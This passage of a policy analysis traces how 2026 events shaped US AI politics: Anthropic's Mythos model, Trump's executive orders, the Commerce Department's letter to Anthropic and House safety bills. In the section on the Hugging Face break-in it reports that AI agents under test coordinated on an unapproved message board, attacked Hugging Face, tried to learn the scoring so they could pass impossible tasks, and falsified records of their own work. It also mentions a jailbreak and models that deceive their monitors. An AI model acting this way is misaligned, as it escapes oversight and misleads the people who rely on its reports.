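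The federal turn towards competition began before the DeepSeek crash. Four days earlier, on 23 January, Trump had signed the executive order that made American dominance the goal. When David Sacks later said that R1 had proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order, he was defending a decision Trump had already made. The event strengthened a frame that was already official policy and gave Congress a specific Chinese company to hold hearings about.

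### A model that its developer held back

Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview has found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in critical infrastructure. The company gave only selected organisations access to the model, through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing such flaws.

On 7 April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of major banks to the Treasury to discuss the cyber risks of Anthropic's new AI model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* says five chief executives attended. Kevin Hassett, the White House's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. He said it was meant to make sure the banks knew about the risks,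 according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Many of the bankers were already in Washington, so the summons may have been less dramatic than it sounded.

Mythos is a borderline focusing event. It revealed the possibility of harm to banks and other particular targets, but it had done no known harm, and some officials probably knew about it before the public did because Anthropic worked with the government on restricting access. Anthropic's decision to hold the model back helped make the improvement news. If the company had put it on general sale with a chart of its test scores, many people might have seen it as one more step in a steady improvement.

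It also fits the safety frame only in part. A thief who uses AI to rob one bank is a problem for the police, but the danger belongs under the safety frame if attackers could bring down many banks at once, or a power grid. Bessent and Powell chose to brief banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system, which suggests they had this kind of danger in mind.

A month later, Anthropic cited the same model as a reason to keep Chinese labs behind. Both arguments rest on Mythos's ability to find serious vulnerabilities, but the first supports limits on who may use such a model, while the second supports limits on who may build one. A government can do both, as Anthropic recommends, but officials who hear only the argument about Chinese labs have no reason to examine American ones.

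### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on a set of hacking exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. It had meant to isolate the AI agents from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents nonetheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

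The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the exercises were scored, rather than to steal answers, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they couldn't complete. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7 per cent of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models independently, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and were not paid, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their analysis. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

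The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and didn't cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. There was far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The evidence for what the investigated agents did is therefore probably stronger than the evidence for why they did it.

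Politicians learned about the incident in stages. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know for a week that its agents had got into Hugging Face. It announced the breach on 21 July, described the message board at a security conference on 5 August, and published its technical report on 26 August, the same day an independent report came out. The incident stayed in the news because investigators kept finding out more about it.

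State officials acted first. In early August, fifteen Republican attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, as Park reported for the news site Forkast. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* blames the company for running an experimental model without adequate safeguards. The fifteen attorneys general belong to the president's party, and they acted against one of the country's leading AI companies a little over a year after *Winning the Race*.

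Hawley opened an investigation in the second week of September through the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which he chairs. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and accused it of leaving important details out of its technical report. He gave the company until 1 October to answer. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published what it learned, and that it was strengthening its security.

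Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies enough access to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that he also cited the attack.

California took longer to act but asked for more. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack and sued on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta argues that the company is a public nuisance under state law because it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled people about the models' safety. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

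OpenAI objected that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The objection may be fair, but it offers little reassurance about the industry.

### Why one resignation travelled so far

Coxon had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". By the next day X had counted more than 115 million views of the post, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

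A resignation like Coxon's comes closer to Kingdon's idea of a focusing event, which includes powerful symbols, than to Birkland's narrower one, because a resignation does no harm in Birkland's sense. Coxon's post gave one well-placed person's beliefs about the future, and the harm he predicted would fall on everyone rather than on a particular community.

Coxon's warning wasn't rare either. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards team, had resigned on 9 February with a warning that the world was in peril. NE Herald's *‘World in peril’: Anthropic Safeguards head Mrinank Sharma quits* (2026) describes a wide debate, but one within the technology community. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had already said much of what Coxon said.

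The two messages differed, however. Sharma wrote poetically, mentioned Rilke, and warned of several connected crises, of which AI was only one. Coxon said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Readers, including senators, could understand this in a few seconds. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

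Coxon was also harder to dismiss as a salesman. People often suspect AI companies of talking about danger to make their products sound powerful. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation.

The timing also differed. Sharma resigned before Mythos and Hugging Face, while Coxon resigned less than two weeks after the two reports on the attack. By September, anyone who doubted that AI systems could escape human control had a recent example to consider. Timing may be the main reason for the difference, but two resignations aren't enough to separate its effect from that of the wording.

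### An event doesn't interpret itself

Officials could have read any of these events differently. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so a senator worried about misuse could have called the release a safety emergency. Officials responding to the Hugging Face attack could have focused on how powerful American agents had become and how soon China would have similar ones, but they didn't, at least in their reported statements.

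One likely reason is that R1 was a Chinese company's success, while the break-in was an American company's failure. If agents from a Chinese lab had attacked Hugging Face, many members of Congress would probably have described it as a Chinese attack and asked for tighter export controls, even if the agents had disobeyed the lab in the same way.

Coxon went further and blamed the race. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports his view that the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety, and ABC News adds that he said the same of their global competitors. Andreessen had cited competition with China as a reason to reject safety rules, whereas Coxon saw competition as a reason to doubt that companies would act safely without them.

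Existing institutions are also equipped to handle a cyber incident. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve oversee banks, so they could warn banks about Mythos within days. Attorneys general know how to demand evidence from a company and sue it. Van Hollen could name agencies with the skills to inspect OpenAI's models. All of them were dealing with a type of problem they recognised, and after July they also had a victim and a company to question.

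A forecast of human extinction gives legislators much less to act on. No agency is responsible for preventing it, nobody has been injured yet, and the proposed remedies tend to be drastic. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. To pass it, Congress would have to accept that an unfamiliar danger is real and agree to an enormous intervention.

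In his letter, Hawley connected the two kinds of concern by referring to Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings, then asking what would happen if agents hacked banks, utilities or critical infrastructure, and who would be liable. A subcommittee can investigate liability for a hack much more easily than it can act on a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

Attention gained this way may lead security institutions to deal with the part of the problem they recognise and leave loss of control to someone else. Banks that repair the flaws Mythos found, for example, are safer from hackers, but the repairs don't make AI agents any more likely to follow instructions. The Hugging Face attack made loss of control harder to set aside, because the hackers were AI agents acting outside their assigned tasks. California's complaint therefore covers both the attack and models that ignore instructions and deceive the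 systems monitoring them.

The November outages show how quickly people who are worried about AI can connect an event with it. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reports in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that neither the government nor the companies had evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

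The episode was indirectly connected to AI, because organisations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found, and hasty repairs can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such a repair. Even so, the episode is weak support for the safety frame. Officials who had treated it as an AI attack would have been wrong, and a false alarm could make the next warning easier to ignore.

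### Did the events matter, or would attention have grown anyway?

Politicians might have turned to AI safety in 2026 without any of these events, and Hugging Face and Coxon may only have given them something to mention when they did. Models were becoming more capable every month, and AI was rising faster than any other issue in Blue Rose Research's ranking of voters' concerns. Members of a House subcommittee were already sharing their fears about the technology at the roundtable that Newsday described in April.

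Politicians' statements at the time provide some evidence. The table includes reasons they stated themselves and reasons that reporters or unnamed sources attributed to them, which are less reliable.

| When, in 2026 | Who | What they did | Reported prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | Fifteen Republican attorneys general | Told OpenAI to preserve evidence | Hugging Face |
| Second week of September | Hawley, Republican | Opened an inquiry | Hugging Face, with the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger |
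| 10 September | Van Hollen, Democrat | Asked for federal access to OpenAI's models | Hugging Face |
| By 10 September | Klobuchar, Cruz and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate | Negotiated a safety bill | Largely Coxon, according to unnamed sources |
| Same week | Ted Lieu, Democrat | Repeated a call for compulsory "kill switches" | Coxon, according to a reporter |
| Same week | Sanders, independent | Announced a ban on superintelligence | Company leaders' admissions that AI is escaping their control |
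| Same week | Bill Foster, Democrat | Backed a House select committee on AI | Voters' concern |
| 16 November | Bonta, Democrat | Sued OpenAI | Hugging Face and later disclosures by OpenAI |

The attorneys general, Hawley, Van Hollen and Bonta, who make up four of the eight rows, each cited a specific event themselves.

Sanders and Foster gave reasons that fit the gradual account better. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) quotes Foster as saying that AI is consistently among the top issues his voters raise, if not the top one. That is hard to reconcile with Blue Rose's national ranking, which put AI 29th, although people who contact their representative may have different concerns from most voters. Klobuchar's public statement about her bill mentioned the risks of AI systems but no particular event.

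Steady growth doesn't easily explain why so much happened in one week of September. The calendar might, because Congress is usually away in August and the midterm elections were two months off. Congress would naturally have responded in September to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in late July. The attorneys general had no recess to wait for, and they acted about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, a month before Coxon resigned. Their demand is the clearest evidence that the Hugging Face incident had an effect of its own.

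Public worry alone also seems insufficient. Most voters already wanted strict AI rules in March 2025, when Washington was turning towards competition.

The proposals, however, were often older than the events. Lieu's kill switch resembles the shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047 from 2024. By mid-September 2026 Newsom had signed SB 813, on independent assessment of AI, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, so the events of 2026 can't have inspired them but may have helped them pass.

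Companies and advocates explained the change differently. On 9 September OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who had invoked the Space Race to argue against state rules a year earlier, called for mandatory national safety requirements. He said they were needed because of "a new chapter in AI capabilities". A week later, 20 organisations told Senate leaders that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers required a strong response, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Both sides were lobbying, so each had reason to choose the explanation that suited its case.

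The events depend partly on the trend, because weaker agents could not have organised the attack on Hugging Face. As models improve, more such incidents become possible, and politicians learn of each one having already heard about the last. Hawley responded to DeepSeek within two days by trying to cut China off from American AI. Twenty months later he was investigating an American company, which he could do without changing his mind about China.

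## How did the White House come to review models while still speaking of a race?

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May 2026 that would let the government examine frontier models before their release. The White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He signed almost the same order twelve days later.

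### Why Trump postponed the order

The government already had access to some models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions earlier agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. On 5 May, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Trump's order would have made this testing more routine. After Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, officials took up the order and spent weeks negotiating its wording. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported it.

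According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks all spoke to Trump in the last hours before the ceremony. Sacks, who had by then left his White House job, reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down and give China an edge, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. Semafor reports that the industry's push worked because it appealed to officials who wanted faster AI development, including some on the vice president's staff.

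The competition argument is weak against a voluntary review, because a company that expected to lose the race by taking part could decline. Sacks's argument therefore depended on his prediction that the scheme would become compulsory. Musk's role is harder to explain, because his company had agreed to pre-release testing two weeks earlier. He may have objected more to a formal system than to the testing itself.

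Trump may also have had reasons unrelated to China. An unnamed source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted" ("doomers" is a dismissive word for people who fear an AI catastrophe). Politico reported that some chief executives couldn't come and would have sent deputies, which would have spoiled the photograph.

He also faced pressure from the other side. Days before the ceremony, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the right had urged him to make testing of advanced models *mandatory*. Inside the government, a group that reportedly included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the order signed.

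### What changed in twelve days

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the leaked draft in full. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives the official text of the signed version.

| | May draft | Signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Longest period of government access | 90 days | 30 days |
| Commerce Department's part | Officials consult the director of NIST | Officials consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
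| Who decides which models are covered | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Same |
| What decides it | A classified test of cyber capabilities | Same |
| Licensing | The section authorises no compulsory licence | Same |
| Language of competition | "Global AI dominance" | Same |

The lobbying firm BGR (2026) also found only two notable differences, the shorter window and the commerce secretary's role. Some in the industry had wanted a 14-day window. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks may have won on timing but lost overall, because Trump signed practically the same document.

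The version Trump refused to sign already contained the language about dominance, so nobody added it to win him over. The competition argument seems to have shortened the review by 60 days without preventing it. But Trump could equally have needed the shorter review as a concession to point to after postponing the order so publicly.

The order counts the 30 days back from the day a developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those partners get the model early so that they can repair weaknesses it finds. News reports often describe the 30 days as the wait before public release, but the public may wait longer, depending on how long the partners have the model before it is released.

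Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, accepted that its 90-day window was a real drawback in a fast-moving race, and they doubted that the government had enough staff. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, so several reviews would have overlapped. A shorter window reduces the delay but gives reviewers less time to find anything.

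Most of the order's binding instructions apply to the government itself. For example, Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening their computer systems against attack and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies could coordinate fixes for software flaws. Developers don't have to take part in the review. Scientific American called the order a fundamental shift from the administration's hands-off approach, while Frazier and Rozenshtein had called the almost identical draft about as modest as such an intervention could be. The shift was that the administration now accepted a regular role for the government.

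Under the licensing clause, nothing in that section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use the section to create one, but they keep whatever powers they have under other laws, and they used one of those powers ten days later.

### The letter to Anthropic

On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

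The government didn't publish its legal basis, but it probably relied on the rules it uses to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Under those rules it can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without public consultation. Rozenshtein thinks this was legally plausible, although it is far from clear that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that in effect made a cyber weapon usable. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

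Three weeks earlier, Sacks had helped stop a voluntary review because it might slow American companies. He now defended taking one company's best models off the market and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of "safety".

The June letter looks like a shift toward safety, but the government may also have been acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already named the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking skills. The case shows that the government was willing to use a binding power over a frontier model, but it is poor evidence of a consistent policy on dangerous models.

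In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without an orderly process, officials would improvise under pressure and probably go too far. By June there was an order, but the framework for carrying it out was still weeks away.

### A rulebook that outsiders can't read

Officials finished that framework by the 1 August deadline and declined to publish it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," one official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement.

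Accounts differ on how much the companies knew beforehand. Axios says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, but Semafor reported on the day of the meeting that the companies had not yet seen any details. Both could be right if officials held back the final version. Semafor also expected the framework to resemble the testing already going on.

The threshold for a covered model is classified and officials share it only "as appropriate", so a developer outside the group may not know whether its own model counts. Outsiders also cannot tell whether reviewers look at anything beyond hacking, such as help with biological weapons or a tendency to escape control.

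On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They included the consumer group Public Citizen, the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, where Adam Thierer works. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), headed by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that officials could use the process to deny the public access to a model, and that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them. It adds that more public discussion would help the government keep "its lead over China in the AI race". Even people who wanted more oversight of the government evidently thought the president would listen to an argument about winning the race.

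### Trump refuses to slow down

By then some of the companies wanted more than a review. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, shaken by the break-in at Hugging Face, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

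In September, Amodei, Altman and Musk asked the industry to slow down. Trump rejected the idea two days later, telling reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

The competition argument is strongest against a one-sided limit on speed, so it is no surprise that Trump refused one after accepting a 30-day review. But the leaders wanted a *coordinated* slowdown, which would have met part of the objection. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his refusal to his view of AI as a contest with China.

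But Trump also doubted the danger. According to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he called the warnings exaggerated and said "negative forces" were making claims about things that wouldn't happen. Someone who believes that would refuse to slow down even if China had no AI industry, so we can't tell whether the race was his deciding reason to continue or just one of them.

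### An accord, a new name and a task force

On 29 September, Trump had lunch at the White House with nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders to discuss the risks of AI. Hours later, he signed an order telling federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence", or SI, in official communications, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that he gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The order leaves existing laws unchanged, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026).

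The new name could confuse the debate over safety. Researchers already use "superintelligence" for the hypothetical technology that Bernie Sanders wanted to ban. If every chatbot in a federal office is now called Super Intelligence, officials will need another word for the technology that people fear.

Technology executives signed a separate accord the same day, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

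On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vance and Bessent are also members. Although an intelligence chief leads the Force, Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

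The Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. California's legislators left compulsory audits out of SB 53, the country's best-known state safety law, so on paper the White House is asking for something that law doesn't require. But missing the deadline breaks no law unless officials can find another power to enforce it.

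### Does a company need permission to release a model?

The official texts contain no general requirement for approval. The table shows what each step in 2026 obliges companies to do.

| Date | Step | Obligation on companies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | Early access, by agreement |
| 2 June | Order on frontier models | None |
| 12 June | Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic | Binding on Anthropic, for two models |
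| 1 August | Review framework | None, as the order makes it voluntary |
| 29 September | Order on the name | None, as it applies to federal agencies |
| 29 September | Accord with technology executives | An agreement, separate from the order |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | None by statute |
| 31 December | Deadline for hiring auditors | No statutory duty from the Force itself |

Practice may differ from the texts. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that officials privately thought a total hands-off approach was untenable, and that fear of cyberattacks had forced them into "improvised regulation twice this summer", first over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

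In two interventions, the government has shown that it can stop a model it objects to, but that is different from requiring companies to get approval before every release. In the better-documented case, Anthropic had already released the models when the government stepped in.

But whether a review is voluntary may not matter much to a company with a lot to lose. After watching a competitor's best products disappear in an evening, its executives would be rash to skip one. It is fair to say that the few labs whose models are very good at hacking can release them only if the government doesn't object. There is no evidence that this is true for other labs.

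### Three explanations

Safety may have gained ground because people began to treat it as a national security issue. Trump revoked Biden's testing rules in January 2025, and less than a year and a half later his own officials were designing a review of models. The Congressional Research Service finds that some tasks in the new order resemble those in Biden's. Bessent and the NSA are also hard to dismiss as doomers. This shift resembles the "subsystem shopping" that Jacobson and her colleagues saw in state legislatures, though it's not clear that safety advocates moved the issue. Treasury officials had their own reason to worry once a model could find flaws in banks' software.

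Another possibility is that the White House took up the part of safety that was useful for competition. Whether the June order covers a model depends only on the model's cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological virus, or that deceived its operators, would fall outside the published test if it was bad at hacking. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack.

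This account also fits the memorandum on accelerating the use of AI in national security, which Trump signed three days after the order. It says that the systems national security agencies adopt should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum addresses loss of control through a quality requirement for government purchases, much as ethics remained in the older federal documents that Schiff studied.

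Bessent, the order's best-known supporter, said in late June that America's "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. The letter to Anthropic seems to fit that view, since it barred foreigners from using the models but left Americans legally free to use them. But export controls target foreigners by design, so the letter's wording may reflect the available law more than anyone's view of the danger.

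The remaining, simpler explanation is that officials reacted to events and kept using familiar language. The order followed Mythos, the letter followed a reported jailbreak, and the lunch followed a summer of incidents and warnings. The order's opening lines about dominance and burdensome regulation are standard for this administration, so they may reveal little about why anyone wanted it. But this explanation doesn't easily account for why Trump signed the order twelve days after it was postponed, since no new incident seems to have changed his mind in that time. The shorter window and pressure from his own supporters are more likely reasons.

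Events probably best explain when the White House acted, and absorption explains what it chose to do. Safety advocates still have more than they had in 2025, because a government that tests models for hacking ability needs people and methods that could later test for other things. Seeing whether the government uses them that way would help distinguish between the explanations.

| What to look for | If security carried safety in | If competition absorbed safety | If officials only reacted |
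|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers test for after a year | Biology and loss of control as well as hacking | Still hacking and military uses | Whatever went wrong last |
| A dangerous American model when China is close behind | Officials hold it back | Officials let it out | Depends on the headlines |
| A year with no incidents | Review continues | Review continues if it helps the lead | Review fades |

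Some of this evidence is classified, but budgets are public. The June order came with no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for its clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. Agencies usually request funds for work they expect to last. The audits due by 31 December could provide evidence sooner if their terms become public. An audit of whether a model resists correction would cover a danger that the June order left out. Checking only for hacking would add little to what the NSA already does.

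## Why had attention not become a federal safety law by December 2026?

The White House can ask frontier developers to hire outside auditors, but only Congress can require all of them to do so by law. By 4 December 2026 Congress had not passed a safety law for frontier models, although most voters, many legislators and some of the largest AI companies said they wanted federal rules.

Every attempt at a federal law in 2026 lacked at least one of the three conditions for Kingdon's policy window, though not always the same one.

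| Attempt | Problem | Solution | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| House roundtable, April | Members had many different worries | No bill on the table | Nobody was seeking votes |
| Great American AI Act, June | Concern growing since Mythos | A detailed draft, with opponents on several sides | Sceptical White House |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Break-in at Hugging Face | A narrower bill | No vote on the House floor |
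| Senate talks, September | Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation | No agreed text | Majority leader involved, but an election close |
| Three bills, December | Still recognised | Three detailed proposals | One Republican sponsor, and a Congress about to end |

### April: many worries and no bill

On 16 April, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable titled "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, raised both competitiveness and safety when he asked the panel whether "in this AI race, we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

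Lawmakers raised very different problems. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) mentions pornographic images of real people, AI's energy use, and models that might refuse to help soldiers kill. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put common-sense guardrails in place.

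The witnesses' advice varied too. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, didn't believe AI would kill everyone but wanted the government to pay for serious safety research. Mark Beall, who in 2025 had told the House select committee about two races, warned that America could lose its edge if Congress failed to act on national security concerns.

No single law could have dealt with all of this. Members elsewhere in Congress were also busy with the war in Iran, surveillance powers and funding for the Department of Homeland Security. These issues, as well as China, competed with AI for attention.

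### June: the price of overriding state laws

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June with two more members from each party. The draft's main duties would apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

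Under the draft, developers would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plan would cover the security of model weights, the response to safety incidents, and dangers from models used inside the company, including a model that gets round oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Independent organisations would audit developers, a requirement that California's legislators had left out of SB 53.

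In return, for three years states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) calls this change "federalization." According to Trahan's office, federal standards would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could enforce those standards.

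Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. A federal floor sets a minimum standard for every developer and lets states demand more, which a ceiling would prohibit. ARI had already paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but also opposed preemption.

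In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. He wanted Congress to fix it and pass it. His position makes sense if states would otherwise have tightened their own laws during the three years, because the country would gain federal audits but lose whatever the states might have added.

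Besides safety groups, groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI judged it inadequate. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and Trump had signed his order for voluntary reviews two days before. Many observers expected the draft to die in committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

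The draft's breadth probably hurt its chances. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists a study of content moderation and a duty to disclose mass layoffs caused by AI, neither closely related to catastrophe. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded by proposing a separate bill on reporting safety incidents. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that he thought it could win support from both parties and move faster alone.

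Preemption presumably made federal rules more acceptable to Republicans and companies, but it also turned many of the people who most wanted such rules against the draft.

### July: a better bill and no vote

Obernolte and Trahan returned with the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. They had dropped much of the June draft and narrowed its preemption. The bill would cover developers based on how much they spent on AI research and development, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. A revenue test, by contrast, can miss a lab that is building a very capable model but has little to sell yet.

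The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* highlights several other changes. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in June. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve no actual harm, so a near miss could count. The government would keep a public register of frontier developers, and its auditors would check each year whether the firms assessing AI companies were still independent of them.

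Those firms would need a federal licence from an under secretary at the Commerce Department, who would also oversee them, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Developers would publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks by the time they released it. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

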